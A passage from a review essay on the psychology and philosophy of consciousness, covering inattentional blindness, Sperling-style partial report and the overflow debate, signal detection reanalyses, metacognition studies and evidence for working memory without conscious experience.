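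Later work falls somewhere in between. In *Object detection in natural scenes*, people did worse at finding animals and vehicles when they had a second task, but their performance dropped much less than it did with coloured discs. In *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes*, a brain response that reflects the meaning of a scene was weaker during the attentional blink, when people who have just picked out one target often miss the next. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017) found that people also often fail to notice summary properties, such as the diversity of colours in a display, when their attention is elsewhere.

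These results suggest that scenes need less attention than coloured discs, but it is harder to say whether scenes need any. Whenever people succeed, a critic can reply that the main task left some attention over. If that reply is always available, no experiment could show that people experience something without attention. When people fail, the main task may have interfered with remembering or judging the scene rather than with seeing it.

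The answer also depends on what counts as attention. *Visual attention in crisis* describes two explanations of how people take in a whole scene. They may spread their attention across it, or a separate pathway may process it without selecting anything. Seeing a scene would involve diffuse attention on the first explanation and no attention on the second, yet both predict similar results in these experiments.

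Researchers have not agreed on whether experience requires attention. In 2012, Cohen and colleagues concluded from the evidence as a whole that attention is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Tsuchiya, Block and Koch (2012) disagreed in their reply, *Top-down attention and consciousness*.

### Not seen, or seen and forgotten

Experimenters usually ask about the gorilla only after it has gone. Jeremy Wolfe suggested in 1999 that people may see unattended objects and immediately forget them, which he called inattentional amnesia. Block has suggested inattentional inaccessibility, in which people experience the gorilla but can never report it, even at the time. A third possibility is that people see something without registering what it is or that it is new.

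It is hard to test whether people see unexpected objects and then forget them, because people who expect to be asked about such objects start looking for them. In 2015, Ward and Scholl found a way to produce inattentional blindness repeatedly in the same people. Their participants failed to report objects even when they knew that something might appear and had been told to report it immediately, which left little time to forget.

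Rensink tested the amnesia explanation in another way, using cues such as arrows as the extra items in the 2025 experiment. If people had experienced the arrows normally and then forgotten them, the arrows they reported as unseen should have worked as well as the ones they reported seeing. But people were slower to pick out the parts of the unseen arrows. Rensink concludes that the failure is mostly in perception, not memory. This counts against the amnesia explanation, but less clearly against Block's view, because an experience that someone cannot access might also be less useful to them.

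### What people know about things they deny noticing

All this research relies on people who say no when an experimenter asks whether they noticed anything. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, point out that someone might say no because she was unsure or feared that saying yes would suggest she had neglected her task. They ran five online experiments with about 25,000 people, each of whom had a single critical trial.

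In Experiment 1, people judged the arms of a cross three times. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared on the left or right for 200 milliseconds. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told everyone that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% chose the correct side.

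To calculate d′, Nartker and colleagues counted "left" as a hit if the line was on the left and as a false alarm if it was on the right. After a small correction, the rates were 72.6% and 45.5%. They then divided by √2, because choosing between two places is easier than judging whether there is a line in one place:

d′ = [z(0.726) − z(0.455)] / √2 = [0.60 − (−0.11)] / 1.41 ≈ 0.51

This is well below what an attentive person would manage, but clearly above zero.

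In three of the experiments, some people saw no extra stimulus but still had to answer the question about noticing, so Nartker and colleagues could count false alarms. In Experiment 5, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a box while an orange or green shape crossed it for five seconds. Of those who had the shape in front of them, 71% said yes, and so did about 7.3% of those who didn't. This gives

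d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.073) = 0.553 − (−1.454) ≈ 2.01

c = −½[0.553 + (−1.454)] ≈ 0.45

So people were reluctant to say yes. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, about 16% would have missed the shape instead of 29%, but about 16% would also have said yes when there was no shape. People may have been right to be cautious, since unusual events are rare.

| Experiment | Unexpected stimulus | Said they noticed nothing | d′ among those who said so | c, everyone |
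|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 200 ms | 28.6% | Side 0.51 | – |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 200 ms | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Red line, 200 ms, with confidence ratings | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (the 204 most confident) | – |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 s | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 s | 29.0% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 | 0.45 |

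The results for side in Experiments 4 and 5 are too small to distinguish from zero. The figure for colour in Experiment 4 is probably too high. People who tracked white squares were more likely to miss a black shape, so those who had noticed nothing could guess "black" and usually be right. Nartker and colleagues chose orange and green for Experiment 5 to avoid this.

### The "super subject"

Researchers normally calculate d′ from many trials with one observer, but here each person can be surprised only once. Nartker and colleagues therefore treated everyone's single answers as if they had come from one observer, whom they call a "super subject".

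The formulas assume that the criterion stays the same throughout, but it will vary across thousands of people. According to Nartker and colleagues, this variation should, if anything, make their estimates of residual sensitivity too low, and it does not affect choices between left and right. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally with and without the stimulus. When they replaced this assumption with two quite different ones for Experiment 5, d′ was 1.90 and 2.12, and c stayed at about 0.44.

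More importantly, we can infer little about individuals from a group average. Those who said no in Experiment 1 were correct about 64% of the time. They may all have had a faint trace of the line, or about 27% may have seen it clearly and said no anyway while the other 73% guessed and were right half the time.

A reviewer whose comments were published with Nartker and colleagues' paper relies on the second interpretation. In Experiment 1, 68 of the people who said no chose the correct side and 39 chose the wrong one. If 39 of the 68 guessed correctly by luck, only 29 had seen the line, and counting those 29 as having noticed it reduces the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. The same calculation for Experiment 5 reduces the rate by less than three percentage points. On this interpretation, inattentional blindness is slightly less common than researchers thought.

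Nartker and colleagues reply that the calculation depends on the false assumption that each person either saw the stimulus or didn't. They think perception comes in degrees, as signal detection theory suggests, so the right question is how sensitive people were. They may be right, but their averages fit both interpretations, so they need other evidence to rule out the reviewer's.

In Experiment 3, the 204 people who were "highly confident" that they had noticed nothing still had a d′ of 0.34. Those who were one step less confident had a d′ of only 0.05, though it should have been higher if awareness simply faded as confidence in "no" rose. The reviewer noticed that 18 of the 204 were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of these were right. The reviewer thinks they misread the scale or clicked carelessly.

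Nartker and colleagues answer that few people who said yes seem to have misread the scale. They add that someone can coherently be sure that nothing was there and also sure that, if something was, it was on the left. Without these 18 people, the group's accuracy would fall from about 59% to about 57%, which is close to the lowest score that can be distinguished from guessing in a group this size. So the result for highly confident people is fragile, though the overall result in Experiment 1 does not depend on it.

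The same reviewer objects that there were no trials on which people attended fully to the extra stimulus, so we don't know how well they could have seen it. This matters more for the line than for the orange or green shape. As Nartker and colleagues say, people looking for the shape could hardly have missed it over five seconds.

### Is residual sensitivity experience?

The sensitivity seems to be real, but it need not be experience. A second reviewer compares it to masked priming, in which people deny seeing a stimulus but can guess its properties better than chance. Blindsight patients do the same. Nartker and colleagues reply that when ordinary people make deliberate judgments about a stimulus, we should presume they are conscious of it unless we have a good reason not to. But their participants were told to guess if they didn't know, and many had just said they noticed nothing, which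 is at least some reason not to presume it. Nartker and colleagues call their claim about awareness "tentative and secondary".

The results show that complete amnesia cannot explain all cases of inattentional blindness, because some information was still available after people had answered other questions. They also weaken the usual argument that experience requires attention, which relies on the assumption that people who answer "no" saw nothing. But they do not show that experience can occur without attention, because if people who said no did have a faint experience of the line, they may also have been paying it a little attention.

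### Attending to things one does not see

If attention were enough for experience, nobody could attend to something without experiencing it. Robert Kentridge and colleagues tested this with G.Y., a man with blindsight. Cues in his blind field made him respond faster to targets in the places they indicated, even though he said he did not see the cues. Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. If he is right, such patients are not clear examples of attention without experience.

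Experiments on people with normal vision avoid this problem. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene found that a masked number affected people's responses only if it appeared when they were expecting a number. Kentridge and colleagues found that masked colours influenced people's responses more if they were attending to the place where the colours appeared. Jiang and colleagues showed erotic pictures to one eye and hid them by flashing bright patterns to the other. The hidden pictures still affected how well people performed a task at the same location, and the effect depended on the viewer's sex and sexual orientation.

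*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) discusses an experiment by Tsushima and colleagues in which people did a task in the centre of a screen while dots moved in the background. The experimenters varied the percentage of dots that moved in the same direction. At 5%, about the threshold for perceiving the motion, people could not reliably tell its direction, yet they did much worse at the central task than at 0%. At 20%, they did as well as at 0%. One explanation is that people can suppress a distraction only if they are aware of it. But the 20% motion was also a stronger signal, and the brain may suppress strong signals whether or not the person is aware of them.

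Someone who thinks attention is enough for experience could say that in these cases people attend to a place and not to the thing in it. But this doesn't fit an experiment in which Norman, Heywood and Kentridge hid the outlines of objects in a flickering display and flashed a visible cue inside one of them. People responded faster to a target in the same hidden object than to a target equally far from the cue in another object. Prinz instead defines attention as the process that makes a content available to working memory. On that definition, none of these people attended to the hidden things, but attention in the usual sense would still not be enough for experience.

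Workspace theorists can accept this, since they already expect attention to strengthen subliminal signals without making them conscious.

### Are attention and experience separate processes?

Koch and Tsuchiya (2007) argued for a double dissociation between attention and consciousness, in which each can occur without the other. They argued that people can attend to things they do not see, and can experience an isolated object, or the gist of a scene, with almost no top-down attention. They also argued that attention and consciousness can have opposite effects. In a later experiment with van Boxtel, they found that seeing a pattern made its afterimage last longer, while attending to the pattern made the afterimage shorter.

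Koch and Tsuchiya's case for experience without attention is weaker than their case for attention without experience. They limit their claim to voluntary, top-down attention. An object alone on an empty screen attracts attention involuntarily, and people who take in the gist of a scene may be attending to it diffusely. So their examples show at most that people can experience things without deliberately attending to them.

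In 2021, Alexander Maier and Naotsugu Tsuchiya updated the argument with evidence from neuroscience that attention and consciousness have different mechanisms. For example, Watanabe and colleagues varied attention and visibility independently in an experiment. A pattern shown to one eye was either visible or hidden by a display shown to the other eye, and people attended either to the pattern or to a stream of letters. Activity in the primary visual cortex depended strongly on whether people attended to the pattern, and hardly at all on whether they could see it.

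This is good evidence that attention and experience are different things, but it does not show that experience can occur without attention. One process can depend on another that has a different mechanism, as a car's engine depends on its fuel pump.

### How attention changes what we experience

Attention could also affect what an experience is like without being necessary for having one. In 2004, Marisa Carrasco, Sam Ling and Sarah Read asked people to look at a central point while two striped patches appeared briefly on either side. Just beforehand, a dot flashed near one patch's location to draw attention there. People had to report the tilt of whichever patch had the higher contrast. They chose the patch near the dot more often than the actual contrasts warranted, as if attention had raised its contrast. An attended patch with 22% contrast looked about the same as an unattended one with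 28%.

Carrasco and her colleagues tested whether the dot changed how the patches looked or only led people who weren't sure to choose the patch near it. They asked people to report the tilt of the patch with the *lower* contrast. A bias towards the dot should still have made people choose the patch near it, but they now chose it less often. The effect also disappeared when the patches appeared half a second after the dot, by which time this involuntary kind of attention has faded.

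In 2008, Schneider and Komlos asked instead whether the two patches had the same contrast, a question they thought was less open to bias. They found no significant effect of attention and concluded that it influences people's decisions, not how things look. Two years later, Carrasco's group found that attention raised apparent contrast with both kinds of question, although the equality question had several drawbacks. The evidence for a change in appearance is now fairly good, but the original experiment could not have established it alone.

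Block uses the result to argue that what an experience is like does not depend only on the properties of the thing one sees. The same patch looks different depending on whether someone attends to it, and neither appearance is an illusion, because there is no correct amount of attention to pay to a patch. He also thinks that what an experience is like depends on more than what the experience represents, though someone could reply that attention makes the representation more precise.

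Even if Block is right, this does not show that experience can occur without attention. Participants had to compare both patches, so they must have paid some attention to the patch away from the dot. The result fits equally well with the view that experience fades as attention is withdrawn and disappears when none is left.

*Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* reports a search for a stage of vision that does not need attention. Eight blue and green rectangles appeared for a quarter of a second, and a cue then pointed to where one of them had been. People knew which colour the cue would usually point to. They remembered rectangles of that colour better if the cue came 600 or 1,200 milliseconds after the rectangles disappeared, but not significantly better if it came within 200 milliseconds. The experimenters conclude that the earliest stage of experience does not need attention.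 But people were waiting for the rectangles and looking for both colours, so they may have attended to all the rectangles at that stage.

### What would settle the question

Researchers need to measure how much attention a task uses without relying on whether people notice the other stimulus. The coloured discs are a start, since people fail to judge them correctly when the central task is demanding. A study could vary the difficulty of the central task, include trials with no extra stimulus and trials with full attention, and measure how accurately people can judge an unattended stimulus. If accuracy fell to chance once there was no spare attention, there would be little reason to think people experienced the stimulus. If it levelled off above chance, people would be getting some information without attention, but researchers would still need to find out whether they experienced the stimulus.

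Forced guesses cannot show whether people experience what they do not attend to, because people can also guess better than chance about masked stimuli. A better test is whether people can do anything with unattended information that they cannot do with masked information. Merikle and Joordens tried this in 1997 with tasks on which people respond differently to words they can see and words that a mask hides. When people divided their attention, clearly visible words had much the same effects as masked ones. This favours the view that people do not experience what they do not attend to. But Block could reply that these tasks depend on access, and that people experienced the words without having access to them.

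*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies less on memory and report. People played a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused half a second after the picture appeared, and people had to say whether they had just seen one. The researchers trained a program to distinguish brain activity on seen and unseen trials, then used it to classify the other trials, on which people weren't asked. Getting an answer almost immediately is a good way to rule out forgetting. But because the program was trained on people's reports, it would have classed any pictures that people experienced but couldn't report as unseen.

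## Does experience hold more than working memory can?

Block's mesh argument depends on the claim, which philosophers call overflow, that people experience the specific shapes of more items than working memory can hold. The main evidence for it comes from experiments in which people see a brief display and learn only afterwards which part of it to report. They report a much larger share of that part than they do of the whole display when asked to report everything, so they must briefly have had information about most of the display. The dispute is over whether they also experienced what they had information about.

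### Cues that come after the display

People who glimpse an array of letters often insist that they saw more than they can name. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, tested this with five trained observers, who saw each card for 50 milliseconds. When he asked them to write down everything, they got about 4.3 characters right on average, even when the card held twelve. Exposures between 15 and 500 milliseconds gave much the same result, so lack of time to look does not explain the limit.

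Sperling then used cards with three rows of four characters. Just after the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone told people which row to report, and they got about three of the four characters right. Because they couldn't know in advance which row he would ask for, Sperling treated it as a sample of the whole card and estimated that people had about 9.1 of the twelve characters available. But when the tone came a second after the card disappeared, people got 38% of the row right, which gives an estimate of 4.6 characters, hardly better than free report.

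Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, combined Sperling's method with change detection. People saw eight rectangles for half a second, a blank screen for 1.6 seconds, then eight rectangles again. They had to say whether the rectangle a line pointed to had changed orientation. The experimenters estimated capacity with the formula from the first section, Cowan's K = N × (H − F). In the invented example there, 75% hits and 25% false alarms with eight items gave a K of 4. If a cue raised hits to 90% and lowered false alarms to 10%, K would be 8 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 6.4.

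The real figures are close to these. People's capacity was about four rectangles when the line appeared with the second set, and six to seven when it appeared during the blank. The line no longer helped once the second set was on the screen, which suggests that the new rectangles overwrote what people had retained of the old ones. When the line pointed first to the wrong rectangle and then to the right one, people did as well as when it pointed only to the right one, so attending to one rectangle did not erase the others.

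In *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) gave ten people three hours of practice, then showed them up to 32 rectangles for a quarter of a second, followed by a second display. A cue marked the relevant rectangle 10 milliseconds after the first display disappeared, one second after it disappeared, or once the second display was on the screen. All the other rectangles turned by 90 degrees between the displays, so that people who remembered the array as one big pattern would answer incorrectly.

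| Experiment | Items shown | Capacity without a cue in the gap | Capacity with a cue in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperling | 12 letters and numbers | 4.3 | 9.1 at once, 4.6 after a second |
| Landman and colleagues | 8 rectangles | 4 | 6 to 7, for up to 1.5 seconds |
| Sligte and colleagues | 32 rectangles | Slightly over 4 | Close to 32 (white on black) or about 17 (red on grey) at once, about 16 after a second |

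The white rectangles on black left a strong afterimage, which explains why people did so well with them at first. A flash of light after the display wiped out this extra advantage, so it probably came from the retina. When the cue came a second later, the flash made no difference, but a pattern of new rectangles reduced people to the level they reached without a cue. Sligte and colleagues conclude that a fragile memory, lasting at least four seconds, lies between iconic memory and working memory. Turning all the other rectangles had made the benefit of the cue look about 20% bigger than it was, but with letters and digits the cue still roughly doubled capacity.

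Fragile memory may not be a separate store. According to *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice*, psychologists widely assume that late cues work within working memory. Botta, Martín-Arévalo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Does spatial attention modulate sensory memory?* that, on this view, a late cue lets people focus on one memory before the next display interferes with it. If so, working memory can briefly hold more than four items, and the experiments don't compare two stores. Botta and colleagues also told people beforehand which of six letters they would probably have to remember, and found that this affected iconic and fragile memory as well as working memory. This counts against Lamme's suggestion that iconic and fragile memory do not depend on attention.

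### What the overflow reading adds

The results so far concern how much information people can retrieve. Block adds that, before the cue, people experienced the specific shapes of all or almost all the items. The psychologist Max Coltheart pointed out that researchers use "icon" both for an image a person continues to see and for information the brain continues to hold. Partial-report experiments measure only the information, so Block needs some reason to think that people's experience is equally detailed.

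Block's main reason is that people report seeing the whole array, and tests show that they have the information one would expect if they were right. He also cites evidence that visual experience can outlast its stimulus. In 1970, G. Engel showed the two halves of a stereoscopic picture to the two eyes in alternation. A single eye's signal lasted only about 80 milliseconds, but people went on seeing depth for about 300. Since the brain needs both eyes' signals to produce this kind of depth, the retina alone cannot explain why the experience lasted. But 300 milliseconds is much less than the four seconds for which Sligte's participants could use a cue.

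Geoffrey Loftus and his colleagues compared people's descriptions of such experiences with their performance. They flashed twelve dots of a five-by-five grid, and then another twelve, which left one place empty. The timing of the two flashes affected both how well people could locate the empty place and, in a separate test, how complete the grid looked to them. The two measures matched almost perfectly. This is a good reason to trust people about whether an image has persisted, but a weaker reason to trust them about how many separate things they experience, because someone could see a grid with a hole in it without experiencing each dot individually.

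### The refrigerator-light illusion

Dehaene and Naccache think that because people could attend to any of the letters, they mistakenly feel that they see every one. Block calls this supposed mistake the refrigerator-light illusion.

One of Block's replies is that people describe the whole array as visible even when nobody asks them to report any particular letter, as the psychologists Gill and Dallenbach found in 1926. He takes this to show that the impression doesn't come from noticing how easily one can pick out a letter. But people have had a lifetime of finding detail wherever they look, so they might expect to find it in a new display without first trying to pick out a letter.

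Block also replies that some illusions disappear once people know about them. Doctors are more reluctant to recommend an operation if they hear that 7% of patients die than if they hear that 93% survive, but not after someone points this out to them. But Block doubts that the array looks any different to people who accept Dehaene's theory. A defender of the theory could answer that many visual illusions persist even when people know how they work. Block responds that the illusion Dehaene proposes would have to be about how things look to oneself, and that he knows of no clear case of such an illusion.

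Dehaene thinks Sperling's participants were wrong about how much detail they were taking in at any one moment, and Block himself discusses another possible case of this mistake. George McConkie and his colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read from a screen and garbled all the text except a few letters to the left of where they were looking and about fifteen to the right. The readers thought the whole page was normal. Block says they were wrong about how their impression of the page had formed, which was over many glances. That may be so, but they also seem to have made the mistake Dehaene describes.

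Dehaene and his colleagues offer change blindness as independent evidence that people overestimate what they see. Block replies, convincingly, that Landman's participants were change-blind when they had no cue in the gap, but the cue revealed that they had retained most of the rectangles. Daniel Simons and Ronald Rensink, two of the psychologists who discovered change blindness, accepted in 2005 that the effect does not show that people represent very little of a scene. People may still overestimate what they see, but defenders of that view need better evidence than change blindness.

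### Seeing letters without seeing which letters

People may experience every item but in less detail than they think. Sid Kouider and Vincent de Gardelle hold that people are aware of letters outside the focus of attention only in a generic or fragmentary way. The philosopher James Stazicker thinks experience can be indeterminate. Someone in the distance can look tall without looking any particular height, and an item could look like a letter without looking like any particular letter. On his view, attending to the letter after the cue makes the experience of it more determinate.

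*We See More Than We Can Report* (Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues, 2014) describes a test by de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Kouider, who showed people faint letters, sometimes with one rotated or flipped, and sounded the cue only after a mask. People could not reliably tell when there was an odd letter outside the row they had to report. Block replied that the faint letters and the mask had probably reduced what iconic memory could hold, so some errors were to be expected. People might also have experienced the odd letter but lost it before they could report it.

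Block's reply to Schlicht, that people notice no vague image becoming specific, applies here too. He adds that people look at Landman's rectangles for half a second, which is long enough to see their orientations clearly. This seems right for the rectangles, since it's hard to imagine seeing one for half a second and having an experience that leaves open whether it is upright or lying on its side. But Sperling's subjects saw twelve characters for a twentieth of a second, and experiencing a stem here and a curve there might be enough for them to say that they had seen letters. The generic reading is therefore more plausible for Sperling's experiment, which made overflow famous, than for the later ones.

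### Can a later cue change the experience?

What people experience sometimes depends on what happens next. If a spot flashes on the left of a screen and another flashes on the right a moment later, people see one spot moving across. They could not have seen it move in that direction until the second flash had occurred. Psychologists call such effects postdiction. Ian Phillips suggests that the tone in Sperling's experiment similarly affects how people experience the letters shown before it. On his view, a person who hears the high tone experiences the top row in detail, but would have experienced a different row that way if the tone had been low.

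On this reading, Sperling's method of multiplying by the number of rows is a valid way to estimate how much information was available, but not how much people experienced. The tone can't affect how much information about the other rows was available before it sounded. But if the tone helps determine what people experience, they may never have experienced all three rows in detail on a single trial.

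Claire Sergent and colleagues found some support for this kind of effect in 2013. They flashed a faint striped patch on one side of a screen, then cued attention to that side up to 400 milliseconds after the patch disappeared. The cue made people better at judging the tilt of the stripes and more likely to say they had seen them. The simplest interpretation is that it made some people see a patch they would otherwise have missed, though Block could say that it kept a weak experience from being forgotten.

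However, Sergent's cue worked for a single patch near the limit of visibility, and Sperling's letters were not so faint. Postdiction is also harder to believe over longer gaps. Landman's cue worked for 1.5 seconds and Sligte's for about four, and it would be strange if what people experienced at the start of a four-second gap depended on what happened at the end. Critics need another explanation for these experiments, such as an illusion or unconscious memory. They can reasonably explain different experiments differently, but Block has a single explanation for all three.

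### Is working memory the right limit?

Peter Carruthers accepts that people experience most of the array in detail but denies that this separates experience from access. He argues that a stimulus can make a content available to the rest of the mind directly, for as long as the sensory activity is strong enough, or top-down attention can sustain the content in working memory after the stimulus has gone. The four-item limit applies only to contents held in working memory. On his account, Sperling's participants briefly had access to nearly all the letters, but could name only about four because the rest faded while they were naming them.

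Carruthers's reading resembles Prinz's view that experience consists in availability to working memory rather than storage in it. It shows that people may experience more than working memory holds without experiencing more than they can access. It fits Sligte's results less well, since direct stimulation cannot explain how people kept 16 rectangles available during a blank second. It also conflicts with versions of global workspace theory in which only one coalition of processors can ignite at a time. A workspace theorist who accepted it would have to accept that the workspace can hold much more, at least briefly, than most descriptions of it allow.

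Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum make a more radical objection. They doubt that vision passes items through a series of stores, each smaller than the last. Roughly, they think the visual system represents features with some uncertainty, and that people make errors because they confuse one item with another or because these representations are noisy. A cue helps people concentrate on the relevant item, which reduces the noise and the confusion.

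Cowan's K illustrates the problem, because the formula assumes that people either have an item in memory or have nothing and guess. Take the invented figures again, with 75% hits and 25% false alarms, then 90% and 10%. The formula says that capacity rose from 4 items to 6.4. But signal detection theory gives another description of the same answers:

d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.25) ≈ 1.35

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) ≈ 2.56

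On this description, people remembered all eight rectangles both times, but remembered each more precisely with the cue. If that is right, the experiments do not show that working memory has a smaller capacity than experience, which undermines step 1 of the mesh argument. But the objection does not settle what people experience. Someone whose visual system represents a letter as "probably an F, possibly an E" might experience an F, or something indeterminate, or nothing.

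### Judging the variety of colours

The experiments described so far all ask about individual items, which people may forget before they can answer. Bronfman and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking about a single property of many items. They showed people 24 coloured letters in four rows for 300 milliseconds. A rectangle marked one row beforehand, and afterwards people had to name one letter from that row. In some blocks they also had to say whether the colour diversity of the other three rows was high or low. In the high-diversity condition each letter could have any of 19 colours, and in the low-diversity condition all the colours came from six neighbouring ones.

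In Experiment 1, people judged the colour diversity of the uncued rows correctly 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In Experiment 2, they held an estimated 3.08 letters of the cued row in memory when they also had to judge diversity and 2.94 when they didn't, so the extra task did not seem to reduce how many letters they remembered. When the experimenters told them to attend to the colours first, the estimate fell to 2.47. The experimenters therefore doubt that people had been glancing at the colours before they turned to the letters.

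Bronfman and colleagues argue that people cannot judge how varied a set of colours is without representing the individual colours as different. They conclude that people briefly experienced the colours of letters they could not have reported one by one. In *Rich conscious perception outside focal attention*, Block welcomed the method because people can detect properties like colour variety "for free", without using up working memory.

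The comparison of 3.08 with 2.94 comes from nine people, too few to rule out a small drop in performance. People could also have judged colour diversity from very few colours. Suppose someone saw just two of the uncued letters, and said "high" if their colours were more than five steps apart on the colour wheel and "low" otherwise. Two colours from a low-diversity display are never that far apart, while two random colours from the full set of 19 are that far apart with probability 8/19, or about 42%. The strategy would therefore be right on all the low-diversity trials and 42% of the high-diversity ones, or 71% overall, which is better than people did. It would work much less well in Experiment 3, where the six low-diversity colours came from all round the wheel, so that experiment is a better test of whether people take in many colours.

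The more common objection is that the visual system could use the individual colours to work out their diversity without the person experiencing them. Emily Ward, Adam Bear and Brian Scholl found evidence for this in 2016. Their participants could judge the colour diversity of letters they weren't attending to, but many said they had little or no awareness of the individual colours. They also failed to notice when every one of those letters changed colour mid-trial. Jackson-Nielsen and colleagues found that participants often missed colour diversity altogether when they were attending to something else, which raises doubt about whether people can judge it without attention.

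Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher, in *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus*, reply that the evidence still favours overflow. Usher and his colleagues later supported this with an experiment on displays that were hard to see. People could tell whether the elements were the same or different only when they could also identify them. This suggests that people use information about the individual elements to judge how they relate. It's less clear that they must do this consciously, or that the result extends to displays in plain view or to judging the diversity of eighteen colours.

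### Inflation and confidence

Hakwan Lau, Brian Odegaard and others think people overestimate the quality of what they see outside the focus of attention, an effect they call inflation. Vandenbroucke (2013), in *The quality of perception without attention*, explains how it might arise. Signals from an unattended place vary more, but people seem to judge them by the same standard. Suppose someone is confident that a stimulus was present whenever the signal exceeds 2, and the average signal from an empty place is 0. If the standard deviation is 1 with attention, she will be confident she saw something on about 2% of blank trials. If it is 2 without attention, she will be confident on about 16%.

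Odegaard and colleagues found something like this with displays that imitate peripheral vision. People were more ready to say they had detected something, and more confident in their answers, even when they performed no better. Whether this makes experience richer depends on one's theory. If inflation affects only people's judgments about their experience, they experience little detail but think they experience more. But on Rosenthal's and Brown's theories, representing yourself as seeing detail is enough for a detailed experience. Inflated experiences would then really be rich, though much of the detail would be wrong.

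Some defenders of overflow say it predicts that people should know as well whether their answers are correct when they answer from iconic memory as when they answer from working memory. Vandenbroucke and colleagues tested this with a version of Sligte's task. They adjusted the number of rectangles so that people were right about 75% of the time in every condition, and asked whether they were sure, doubtful or guessing. They measured metacognitive sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly. In the 24 people they analysed, the score for iconic memory did not differ reliably from the score for working memory, and the score for fragile memory was higher.

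People in this experiment said "change" more readily when the cue came early, which could have distorted the scores. In a second experiment, every rectangle changed, and people had to say whether it had turned clockwise or anticlockwise. Vandenbroucke again reports equal metacognition. The experiments were published in 2014 as *Accurate Metacognition for Visual Sensory Memory Representations*, and readers of that version disagree about the second one. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, take the second experiment to show lower metacognitive sensitivity for iconic memory than for working memory.

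Comay and colleagues ran a larger experiment, registering their hypotheses in advance and analyzing data from 101 participants. People saw a ring of letters for 250 milliseconds. After a blank of either 250 or 8,000 milliseconds, the experimenters named one letter, and people clicked where it had been and rated their confidence from one to four. The short blank was meant to test iconic memory and the long one working memory. No cue marked a location, so people could not prepare to report one item at the expense of the rest. The number of letters went up after each correct answer and down after each mistake, which kept accuracy at about 50% in both conditions.

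As usual, people could handle more letters after the short blank, but after the long one their confidence was a better guide to whether they were correct. The difference was moderate (d = 0.47), though only about 0.03 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. Comay and colleagues found no inflation in their planned analysis, because people were slightly less confident after the short blank once accuracy and the number of letters were taken into account. They point out that their task requires people to identify letters, whereas the evidence for inflation comes mainly from tasks that suit peripheral vision.

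They conclude that people have less conscious access to the extra information in iconic memory, which seems fair. Their result is weaker evidence that people do not experience it. People who waited eight seconds also had that time to consider how well they remembered the letters, which may have improved their confidence ratings. Metacognition for iconic memory was worse but still above chance. Someone who experienced a letter-like shape in the right place, without experiencing it as a particular letter, would have scored as if she had seen nothing useful.

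Using metacognition to find out what people experience before a cue has a more general problem. In both Vandenbroucke's experiments and Comay's, people rated their confidence after they had learned which item to report and had tried to retrieve it. By then, any item they could retrieve was available to reasoning, whether or not it had been before. Good metacognition for iconic memory counts against the view that people answer from information they are unaware of having, as patients with blindsight do when they guess. But it doesn't show that they experienced the item before the cue, since the cue might have made it conscious. Poor metacognition is just as hard to interpret, because a detailed experience that faded before the question came would lower the scores just as an experience without that detail would.

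## Can working memory hold what is not experienced?

Block's overflow argument is about things that people may experience but cannot keep in working memory. People may also keep things in working memory that they do not experience. If so, being in working memory is not enough to make something conscious. Workspace theorists, who think that broadcast in the workspace is enough for consciousness, would then have to separate working memory from the workspace. Prinz would also have a problem, because he thinks that experience consists in availability to working memory, and anything that got into working memory was presumably available to it.

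### Remembering what one did not see

Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto reported the first experiment on this question in *Working memory without consciousness* (2011). A tilted patch of stripes appeared for about 17 milliseconds. Up to five seconds later, participants saw a second, clearly visible patch and judged whether it was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. They also rated how well they had seen the first patch, from one to four. When they gave the lowest rating, they were still right about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they did better than chance even when visible distractors appeared during the delay.

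In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) made lucky guesses much rarer by flashing a small square at one of 20 places on a circle. They masked the square and, 2.5 to 4 seconds later, asked 17 participants where it had been. Participants chose exactly the right place on 69.1% of trials when they had seen the square at least a little, and on 22.4% of trials they rated as unseen, against 5% by chance. A distracting square during the delay made no difference. In a second experiment, people also had to remember either one digit or five. With five digits, they placed unseen squares roughly correctly as often as with one, but less precisely. So whatever stores the unseen square's location is probably not completely separate from ordinary working memory.

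Unseen information can apparently last longer than this. In *The conjunction of non-consciously perceived object identity and spatial position*, Bergström and Eriksson (2015) hid objects shown to one eye by flashing patterns to the other, and people did as well on the memory test after 15 seconds as after five. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) reported that people can also retain the order in which two unseen squares appeared.

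### Cautious ratings and early guesses

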